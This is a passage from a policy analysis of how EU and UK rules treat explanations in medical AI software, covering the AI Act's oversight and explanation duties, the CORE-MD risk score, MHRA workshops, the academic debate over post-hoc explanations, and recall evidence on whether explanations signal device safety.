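Nonalgorithmic goes further, claiming that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's device review. That overlooks the review criterion, because software does not qualify for the exemption if its developer reveals nothing about how it reaches its advice. But the FDA's detailed list of disclosures is only a recommendation, and the agency doesn't routinely check exempt software before hospitals use it.

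## Explanation in European and British medical device rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a patient. Its class then depends on its purpose and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Showing an explanation on the screen doesn't change whether the software is a device or which class it falls into.

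Rule 11 of the regulation sets the classes for software:

| Purpose of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs if a change could mean immediate danger |
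| Any other medical purpose | I |

Manufacturers of most class I software can declare for themselves that it complies. For higher classes, a notified body must assess the software before it goes on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations approved by national authorities for this work.

The ten-year heart-risk score from the previous section would be at least class IIa, because doctors use it to decide on treatment. Software that recommends vasopressor doses for sepsis would probably be class III, since a wrong dose can kill. Adding a list of the most important variables, or even replacing the model with one that anyone could read, would not change its class.

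### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so the label covers class IIa tools as well as the most dangerous ones.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer's instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore seems to allow an opaque system that doesn't explain individual results, provided that users can tell what those results mean and how far to trust them.

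Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias by name. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever tools are available for that;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

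Research on prescribing alerts suggests that making clinicians aware of overreliance may do little to reduce it, and Article 14 does not require developers to show that clinicians reject wrong advice. A system could be fully compliant even if a clinician reads a warning about overreliance and still follows every recommendation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they think the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works.

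However, this right covers only systems listed in the act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. The list does not include systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose scan the software misread would not be entitled to an explanation. Annex III does include the triage of emergency patients, so a patient whom software placed too low in the queue might be entitled to one.

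The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc takes this to mean that explanation rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, come first. Those rights mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they would rarely help a patient whose doctor considered the software's advice before deciding.

### When the duties apply

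The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons for changing the act include the late arrival of technical standards and national oversight bodies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

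The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to have kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Omnibus did not move the dates of duties it did not address. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed parts include the rules that make a system high-risk, so it is unclear whether a patient could use the right before December 2027.

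Medical devices may never face all of the AI Act's duties. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit a requirement of the Act where the law on a particular product already protects people equally well. The Medical Device Regulation has its own detailed rules on instructions for use, so Article 13 of the Act is an obvious candidate. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce user errors, but it doesn't mention automation bias, so Article 14 is harder to replace. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

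The act also exempts high-risk systems that are on sale before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using diagnostic software in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14.

Before the Omnibus, hospitals and developers also had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures that support such knowledge. Yet most clinicians in Jabbour's chest X-ray experiment did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

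### The CORE-MD score

Under European guidance, medical software needs clinical evidence, but the guidance doesn't specify in detail how much an AI system needs before it goes on sale. The EU funded a consortium, CORE-MD, to advise on this question for high-risk devices. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score with three components. Two of them give 1 to 3 points each. The third, clinical performance, adds two ratings of 1 to 3 points each, so the total runs from 4 to 12.

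| Component | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | Output strongly linked to the patient's condition, easy human oversight, full transparency | Moderate link, difficult oversight, incomplete transparency | Weak link, no possible oversight, no transparency |
| Technical performance | Tested on data from a broad range of other settings | Tested on data that differ only partly from the training data | Tested only on data from the same setting |
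| Clinical performance: the patient's situation | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
| Clinical performance: the software's function | Informs a decision | Drives a decision | Diagnoses or treats |

A high score means the manufacturer should carry out extensive clinical evaluation before approval. For a tool with all 12 points, this would probably include a randomised trial. A tool with a low score could go on sale after a smaller evaluation, with more evidence to follow once clinicians are using it.

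Even when the total is low, Rademakers and colleagues recommend extensive evaluation if clinical performance scores 5 or more, or if clinical and technical performance together score 6 or more. The second rule covers every case the first does, because technical performance always adds at least one point.

Suppose two tools estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia, to help doctors decide whom to admit. The first is a readable model that shows what each input adds to the risk, and its developer has tested it at many outside hospitals. The second is a deep neural network that displays only a percentage, and its developer has tested it only at the hospital that supplied the training data. If pneumonia counts as serious and both tools drive the decision to admit, the scores would be:

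| | Readable tool | Opaque tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | 1 | 3 |
| Technical performance | 1 | 3 |
| Patient's situation | 2 | 2 |
| Software's function | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |
| Clinical and technical performance only | 5 | 7 |

The readable tool could take the easier route, while the opaque one would need extensive evaluation. The opaque tool's weak testing alone would require that evaluation. If its developer replaced the network with a readable model but did no more testing, the total score would fall to 8, with 7 points still coming from clinical and technical performance.

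Transparency therefore has limited influence on the result. It can change the total by at most two points, and it isn't a factor in the other two rules. The ratings for technical performance, situation and function can combine in 27 ways, and 17 of these require extensive evaluation however transparent the tool is.

### What counts as transparent

The clinical association component combines three things that don't always go together. A deep network might predict heart failure reliably in many studies and still be opaque, and the table of points has no row for a strong association without transparency. Rademakers and colleagues do say a further study could lower the points of a system that had only found clusters in unlabelled data. Good evidence can apparently make up for some opacity, but assessors could easily disagree about how much.

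Their example of an opaque tool with the best possible rating is software that outlines a structure on a scan. Nobody can follow how the network chose the outline, but the tool gets 1 point because a clinician can easily check whether the outline drawn over the image is in the right place. A heat map does not let a clinician check a diagnosis in this way.

A manufacturer can't earn a better score by promising that a clinician will confirm each result. Rademakers and colleagues exclude such promises because they can't know how skilled the clinician will be. They add that no rigorous method yet exists to ensure that explanations help users recognise poor advice, or to prevent automation bias, and that the score could change if somebody develops one. This position is much more consistent with the experiments in earlier sections than a rule based on the assumption that clinicians will use whatever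 they can review. But it is slightly inconsistent with giving points for easy oversight, because a clinician who could check an outline may still not do so.

The score doesn't cover large language models. Assessors are also advised to consider the most critical way people might use a tool, since use often drifts from the stated purpose. An assistant that answers any medical question would nearly always get a high score under that advice.

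### How much support the score has

The consortium developed the score through a Delphi process, in which experts vote on statements and the organisers revise those that fail. Thirty-three clinical experts voted on 11 statements in 2023, and each statement needed 70% support to pass. Six failed, and 26 experts voted on revised versions in a second round.

Ninety percent of the experts supported basing evaluation on risks and benefits, 80% supported the idea of a scoring system, and 88% agreed that low-risk tools with a clear benefit could go on sale with less evidence if formal follow-up was required. The FDA has tried certifying software companies on the quality of their processes and then requiring less of each product. The experts did not agree to include such a scheme, which might shut out small companies and universities.

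These votes show that clinicians find the approach sensible, but not that tools with high scores harm more patients or that different assessors would give the same tool the same score. Rademakers and colleagues call for scientific evaluation of the score. The score has no official status, although the consortium presented it to the EU groups that write guidance on devices.

### The AI Airlock workshop

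Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work through the problems of real AI products before the rules are settled. On 18 March 2025, the Airlock held an online workshop on explanations with people from the health service, industry, universities and government. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, published that October, summarises the discussion and is not formal policy.

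The workshop used a real product, OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts details from a patient's records, and another matches them to treatments in guidelines, clinical trials and other sources. In small groups, participants considered three ways to explain its suggestions:

- a written statement of how the system works in general;
- a step-by-step display of how it went from the patient's record to a suggestion;
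- a SHAP chart of how particular words in clinical reports affected the information it extracted.

Participants in the workshop, which MHRA calls a simulation, discussed the explanations but did not use them to treat simulated patients. The workshop is evidence of what people in the field want, which is a poor guide to what helps them, as discussed in earlier sections.

Participants wanted different explanations for different users. Developers need enough detail to find and fix faults, while clinicians need to know whether a suggestion fits accepted practice. For busy clinicians, participants favoured a short summary with further detail on request. They also wanted the display to show which sources or patient details were missing. This seems especially useful for OncoFlow, because a patient's wishes and home life often don't appear in the record but can determine which cancer treatment is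 suitable.

The participants suggested that MHRA set separate criteria for each user group and endorse a standard template for written statements. They also recommended model cards and careful testing of explanations with their intended users. This testing would do more for safety than a template if it included incorrect as well as correct advice.

Participants also thought that agreement between explanation methods might be a sign of reliability, and they saw value in checking whether explanations match what clinicians consider plausible. These suggestions were weaker because neither check establishes that an explanation is faithful.

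The group was more sceptical about human oversight. Participants noted that clinicians may doubt their own judgement when they override a system, as the heart-sound experiment also suggested. They also asked how anyone would detect errors in a system too complex to follow. Earlier MHRA work had found that explanation methods often add another layer to a model without revealing how it works. Under a British standard that the report describes, some systems can remain opaque, but their developers are asked to justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

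### A pilot study with eight clinicians

An earlier MHRA project did observe clinicians using explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops of an expert group that the agency convened, followed by a small experiment. The workshops and the experiment both concerned models that predict whether a patient is at high risk of a heart attack, based on artificial records that imitate those of real GP patients.

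The expert group compared three models. Logistic regression, which is simple enough to read directly, had an AUC of 0.90. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.96, and a neural network, the most opaque of the three, had an AUC of 0.80. The regulators in the group preferred simpler models where these perform about as well as complex ones, and here logistic regression did better than the neural network.

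The group also saw LIME explanations of two of the network's predictions. The network was 97% confident in both, but one was wrong. The data scientists thought the LIME charts were simple, while the clinicians found them hard to interpret and too slow to use in a busy clinic. Another display proposed changes that would turn a high-risk patient into a low-risk one, but one of those changes was to make the patient younger.

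For the experiment, the researchers showed ten artificial patients to eight practising clinicians who had not been in the expert group. The clinicians judged each patient alone, then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The paper mostly reports the view of the group as a whole:

| Patient's actual risk | Network's prediction | Clinicians' view before advice | Patients |
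|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 4 |
| High | Low | High | 1 |
| Low | Low | High | 4 |
| Low | High | Low | 1 |

The clinicians were right about six of the ten patients and the network about eight. They disagreed on six patients, and the clinicians switched to the network's answer for five of them. One switch was a mistake, apparently for the high-risk patient whom the network had classified as low-risk. The other four must then have been for the patients the clinicians had been too pessimistic about, which would bring the group to nine right.

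The group accepted good advice in all four cases where it could help and resisted bad advice in one of two. Two cases are far too few to measure resistance. In the case where the group followed bad advice, it wrongly classed a patient as low-risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error because the patient may go without treatment. The explanation stressed that this patient did not have angina, an irregular heartbeat or kidney disease. These are real reasons for reassurance, but they may have drawn attention away from the diabetes and other warning signs that the clinicians had noticed on their own. The regulators saw the change of mind as a sign of automation bias or misplaced trust.

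Alattal and colleagues report that explanations increased trust and accuracy, but every clinician saw the explanations together with the prediction and its confidence. The clinicians might have improved just as much with the prediction alone, since the network was right more often than they were. Some of the clinicians' false alarms may not have been errors, because a patient recorded as low-risk could have had a heart attack after the record ended.

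The researchers recommend using simple models where possible, comparing several models before choosing one, and training clinicians to know when to reject advice. They also want developers to design explanations with clinicians who have varied experience. The disagreement over the LIME charts supports this last recommendation.

### British policy in 2026

Britain has since begun a wider reform. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which MHRA set up to advise the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the acceptance does not immediately change the law.

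The main change is a shift from a single assessment before sale towards monitoring throughout a product's life. Monitoring suits automation bias fairly well, because a regulator could learn how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice, which inspecting the software cannot reveal. It would work only if hospitals recorded what clinicians thought before they saw the advice, or at least recorded when they overrode it.

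Several recommendations concern the people who use the software. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes a plan for MHRA guidance on human factors (how people work with a device) in design and testing. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists another recommendation, that healthcare providers train their staff to use AI. According to Patient Safety Learning, health professionals had told the commission that a lack of such training could increase automation bias.

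Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says that Britain may require manufacturers to provide model cards and labels that are updated as the software changes. Britain would then introduce model cards soon after the United States abolished its requirement for them in health record software.

The commission also wants MHRA to clarify when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices, according to the trade body techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. This could give Britain its own exemption, but the effect would depend on how MHRA defines low risk. A definition based on possible harm to patients would resemble the EU's classes, while one based on whether a clinician can review the advice would rest on the same untested assumption as the American rule.

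## Whether an explanation tells a regulator how risky a device is

Regulators cannot test every device thoroughly, so they look for features that suggest which ones need the most attention. The fourth US criterion and the CORE-MD score both treat a system that people can review or understand as less of a concern. This could be right if explanations make devices safer by helping clinicians reject wrong advice, but the experiments in earlier sections gave little support for that. It could also be right if explanations are more common among safe devices, perhaps because careful developers tend to add them. A regulator could then use explanations as a sign of safety even if clinicians never looked at them.

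### What a risk signal has to do

A feature is a sign of safety only if it is more common among safe devices than among unsafe ones. As an invented example, suppose a regulator oversees 900 safe devices and 100 unsafe ones, and that 80% of the safe devices and 70% of the unsafe ones offer explanations.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
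| Tools with an explanation | 720 | 70 | 8.9% |
| Tools without one | 180 | 30 | 14.3% |

Knowing that a tool has an explanation lowers the estimated chance that it is unsafe only from 10% to 8.9%, which is of little use to a regulator. If the regulator reviewed only the 210 tools without explanations, it would examine 30 of the unsafe tools and miss 70. A random sample of 210 tools would include about 21 unsafe ones.

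The general rule is

odds of being unsafe, given the feature = odds before × (share of unsafe tools with the feature / share of safe tools with it).

Here the initial odds that a tool is unsafe are 100 to 900, and the ratio is 70 / 80, close to 1, so the odds barely change. If 80% of safe tools but only 20% of unsafe ones passed some test, a pass would lower the chance that a tool is unsafe from 10% to 2.7%.

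An explanation probably does little to help a regulator tell safe tools from unsafe ones, because a developer can easily add one to either. Free software can produce SHAP values or a heat map for a finished model without changing its predictions. Even if careful developers provide explanations more often today, that difference would shrink once regulators rewarded them, because developers of weak tools have the most to gain from avoiding closer review. Regulators need evidence that is harder to obtain for an unsafe tool than for a safe one, as a good result in an independent trial usually is.

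A regulator can learn much more from what an explanation shows than from the fact that a device provides one. For instance, a regulator who saw what DeGrave and colleagues found in the COVID-19 detectors would have an excellent reason to refuse them. But finding such problems requires access to the model and someone with time to study it. A form on which the developer ticks "explanation provided" is not enough.

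### The case for testing instead of explaining

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators should not make explanations a condition of approval. A typical post-hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler model that is trained to imitate the device's model rather than to detect the disease, so its reasons may have nothing to do with the original prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works.

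They also doubt that such explanations help after something has gone wrong. An investigator who relies on an approximate account of the model may look in the wrong place, and a modern system may contain several opaque parts that each need a separate approximation. A legal requirement for such explanations could also favour models that a simple formula can imitate, which might exclude the most accurate ones for images or genetic data.

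Their alternative is to test how a device performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial. Babic and colleagues compare AI with medicines, arguing that a doctor may know nothing about the trials behind an approved drug but can trust that other experts examined them. The comparison holds as long as someone has done equivalent testing and review for the software.

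Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar case in the same year, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. In a passage quoted in Gerdes (2024), *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, they conclude that unless explanation methods improve substantially, people should treat these systems as black boxes and justify their use by reliable, experimentally confirmed performance. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but they object to using them for individual patients, because the clinician has to guess whether a particular explanation makes sense.

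In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi did argue for another kind of openness, saying that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data left out patients like theirs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still describes post-hoc methods as unstable and insufficiently validated in clinical use.

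### Models that a reviewer can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts post-hoc explanations but wants developers to replace opaque models with interpretable ones. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, so any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the clinician can't tell which patients those are.

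Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a secret program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The formula depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, since it could produce the same pattern from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

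A related problem is that a heat map can look the same for a wrong answer as for the right one. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers usually show only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't notice. A regulator could check for this quite easily by asking for the maps of the wrong answers too.

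Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different methods varied in performance by at most 1%. Readability mattered more because it helped the team find faults in the data. This argument is strongest for structured data such as laboratory results, but it does not always hold even there. In MHRA's heart-attack project, the readable model did better than the neural network but worse than the random forest. The argument is weaker for images, and Babic and colleagues warn that insisting on readable models would mean giving up deep learning.

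A readable model lets a reviewer find a dangerous pattern before it harms a patient. In a well-known case, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and asthma appeared to lower the risk because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. A tool that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Anyone reading a simple model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why.

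Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of its scores will be based on at least one wrong input (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs.

But a readable model helps only if someone competent reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, cited in Ghassemi's talk, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it showed its formula than when it showed nothing about how it worked. So a regulator shouldn't assume that users will find the faults in either a readable model or an explained one.

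Rudin proposes two regulations. The stronger would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The second seems easier to enforce and would at least show whether the opaque model is more accurate, although a developer has little incentive to build a strong competitor to its own product.

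### Replies in defence of explanations

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to critics that developers can use both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, the developer can drop the model before anyone pays for a trial. Explanations can also help identify groups of patients for whom a model is biased.

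This is their best argument, and the audits of skin and X-ray classifiers support it. But it applies to developers and reviewers who can experiment on the model. It gives no reason to think that showing explanations to clinicians makes a device safer.

Cinà and colleagues defend some explanations for use in patient care. They argue that a coloured patch on a scan could mean several things, whereas a doctor knows what a glucose level is and can object if the software treats a worrying one as harmless. This is plausible, but in the first sepsis experiment, showing doctors a list of familiar variables did not measurably change the doses they chose.

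They also reject the comparison with medicines. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because somebody has to understand how the equipment can fail, and AI can fail in unusual ways. For example, it may become less reliable when the patients or the data change, and a trial completed before the change would not show this. However, repeated testing would also detect the problem and measure its size. Even these defenders suggest only that regulators permit explanation methods without prescribing one and ask developers to justify the method they chose.

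Gerdes argues that patients need explanations to give informed consent, an argument that has little to do with error rates. If a well-tested but opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, her doctor cannot discuss the choice properly with her without some account of why. Gerdes therefore wants both thorough testing and explanations that, even if incomplete, are useful in the particular consultation.

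The woman needs reasons for such an operation, but a post-hoc explanation might give her the wrong ones, which would undermine her consent more than telling her that the system's reasoning is unknown. Her doctor could instead discuss her own risk of further cancer and the evidence for each treatment, and decline to follow the software if they did not support surgery.

Gerdes also discusses a proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients should have a right to contest AI advice. To do so, patients would need information about the data, possible bias, the system's accuracy, and its role in the decision. Most of this information concerns how the system was tested and is used, and a heat map would supply almost none of it. A legislator might still want to guarantee patients an explanation out of respect for them, but the explanation would not measure how dangerous the device is.

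### Unexplained tools at lower risk

A middle position would permit opaque tools without explanations, at least where the risk is lower, if they pass strict tests. Its defenders point out that doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked. They argue that patients deserve good reasons for using a treatment, but that trial results and a proper approval process can supply those reasons without an explanation of how the treatment works.

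On this view, explanation methods would still have a place in audits. If a tool had performed well for years in varied hospitals but its SHAP values made no clinical sense, the strange values would justify further research and closer monitoring, but not withdrawal, because patients would lose a tool that demonstrably works. In return, developers would have to meet higher standards of evidence before sale and accept regular independent audits afterwards.

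Gerdes describes a suitable case, in which a Danish hospital uses an opaque algorithm to score knee arthritis and sort patients whose family doctors have referred them for an MRI scan. A mistake would probably delay a scan, which is much less serious than an unnecessary operation.

The position depends on defining "lower risk" by the harm a mistake could do, as the European device classes are meant to. It also may not suit decisions about fairness. Babic and colleagues make an exception for software that rations scarce resources, such as dialysis machines, where they would accept a less accurate model so that everyone can see the rules in advance. The public may not agree, since the English citizens' juries overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanations for matching donated kidneys to patients.

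### Evidence from devices on the market

If explanations were a good sign of safety, devices that offer them should have fewer recalls, fewer reported harms or lower error rates than devices that don't. A search found no studies that compared marketed devices in this way. Studies of other device characteristics show what such evidence might look like.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% among devices with a clinical performance study (13 of 505) and 7.8% among those without one (17 of 218). The other 13 recalled devices were among the 180 for which this information was missing.

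The signal test works on these figures too. Leaving out devices with missing information, 71% of those not recalled had a clinical study, compared with 43% of those recalled. This gap is much bigger than the one between the invented 80% and 70%, but some of it may reflect other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the researchers' model gave a risk of recall within a year of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. None of the characteristics the researchers tabulated concerned explanations.

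Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer association. They linked 60 of 950 devices to recalls. After adjustment, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch early, but large companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. Public ownership could therefore predict recalls well without making a device more dangerous.

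The closest comparison involving explanations comes from research models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method. Models in those studies outlined tumours slightly better than those in the other studies, with an average overlap score of 0.916 compared with 0.891, where 1 is perfect. The review suggests that teams who invest in explanations may do stronger work overall, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498).

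A study of how recalls relate to explanations would be hard to interpret. When a doctor follows wrong advice from software that is performing as advertised, there may be no fault to justify a recall, and the error may go unreported. Good explanations could also make a device look worse by helping users notice and report its faults. Comparing the same tool with and without its explanation avoids both problems.

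### What a regulator could ask for

*Should AI-enabled medical devices be explainable?* (Matulionyte, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) concludes that most people with a stake in medical AI need openness about how developers build and check a device more than technical explanations. A regulator benefits most from checking what clinicians do when the device is wrong.

A developer could measure this in a reader study of cases where the system's advice is wrong, comparing clinicians' accuracy without the advice, with the advice alone, and with the advice and its explanation. The wrong advice should come from mistakes the system actually made, and someone other than the developer should select the cases. Otherwise the developer could fill the study with errors that any clinician would catch, like the extreme doses in the sepsis simulation.

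If clinicians also answer before they see the advice, the study can report RSR. The regulator should ask for RAIR as well, because a tool that everyone ignores would have a perfect RSR.

Such a study has to be fairly large. To estimate an RSR of about 65% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 350 decisions in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. The CORA study had 48 such decisions out of 736, so at that rate it would have needed about 5,400 in total. If half of the advice were wrong, and clinicians were right at first in half of those cases, 1,400 decisions would be enough, or 70 clinicians judging 20 cases each. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble each other.

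So much wrong advice might make clinicians unusually suspicious and would distort their average accuracy. The regulator could correct the average by putting the system's real error rate into the formula from the first section. The regulator could also use the formula to calculate how much accuracy the system could lose at a new hospital before the explanation did more harm than good.

Error rates by patient group would reveal another danger, that a tool is much less accurate for some patients than for others. Suppose a tool is wrong for 10% of 1,000 patients. That could mean 8% of the 900 patients under 75 and 28% of the 100 who are older. The overall rate would hide this difference, while a table by age would expose a model like the biased pneumonia one without anyone having to interpret the highlighted parts of an image. Developers rarely seem to publish such tables. According to *Generalizability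 of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only one of those studies gave results by sex and two by age.

Explanations can help the regulator choose which groups need separate error rates. If an audit suggests that a skin classifier responds to the darkness of the skin around a lesion, the regulator can ask for error rates by skin tone.

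These requirements would cost far more than adding a heat map, and the expense would be hardest on small companies. A regulator could require the reader study only for tools whose mistakes could seriously harm patients, and require only error rates by group for the rest. Lee and colleagues suggest spreading the cost another way, by issuing clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirmatory data. A company could then start selling a tool while it collected the evidence, although the first patients would bear more of the risk. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls they counted came within a year of clearance.
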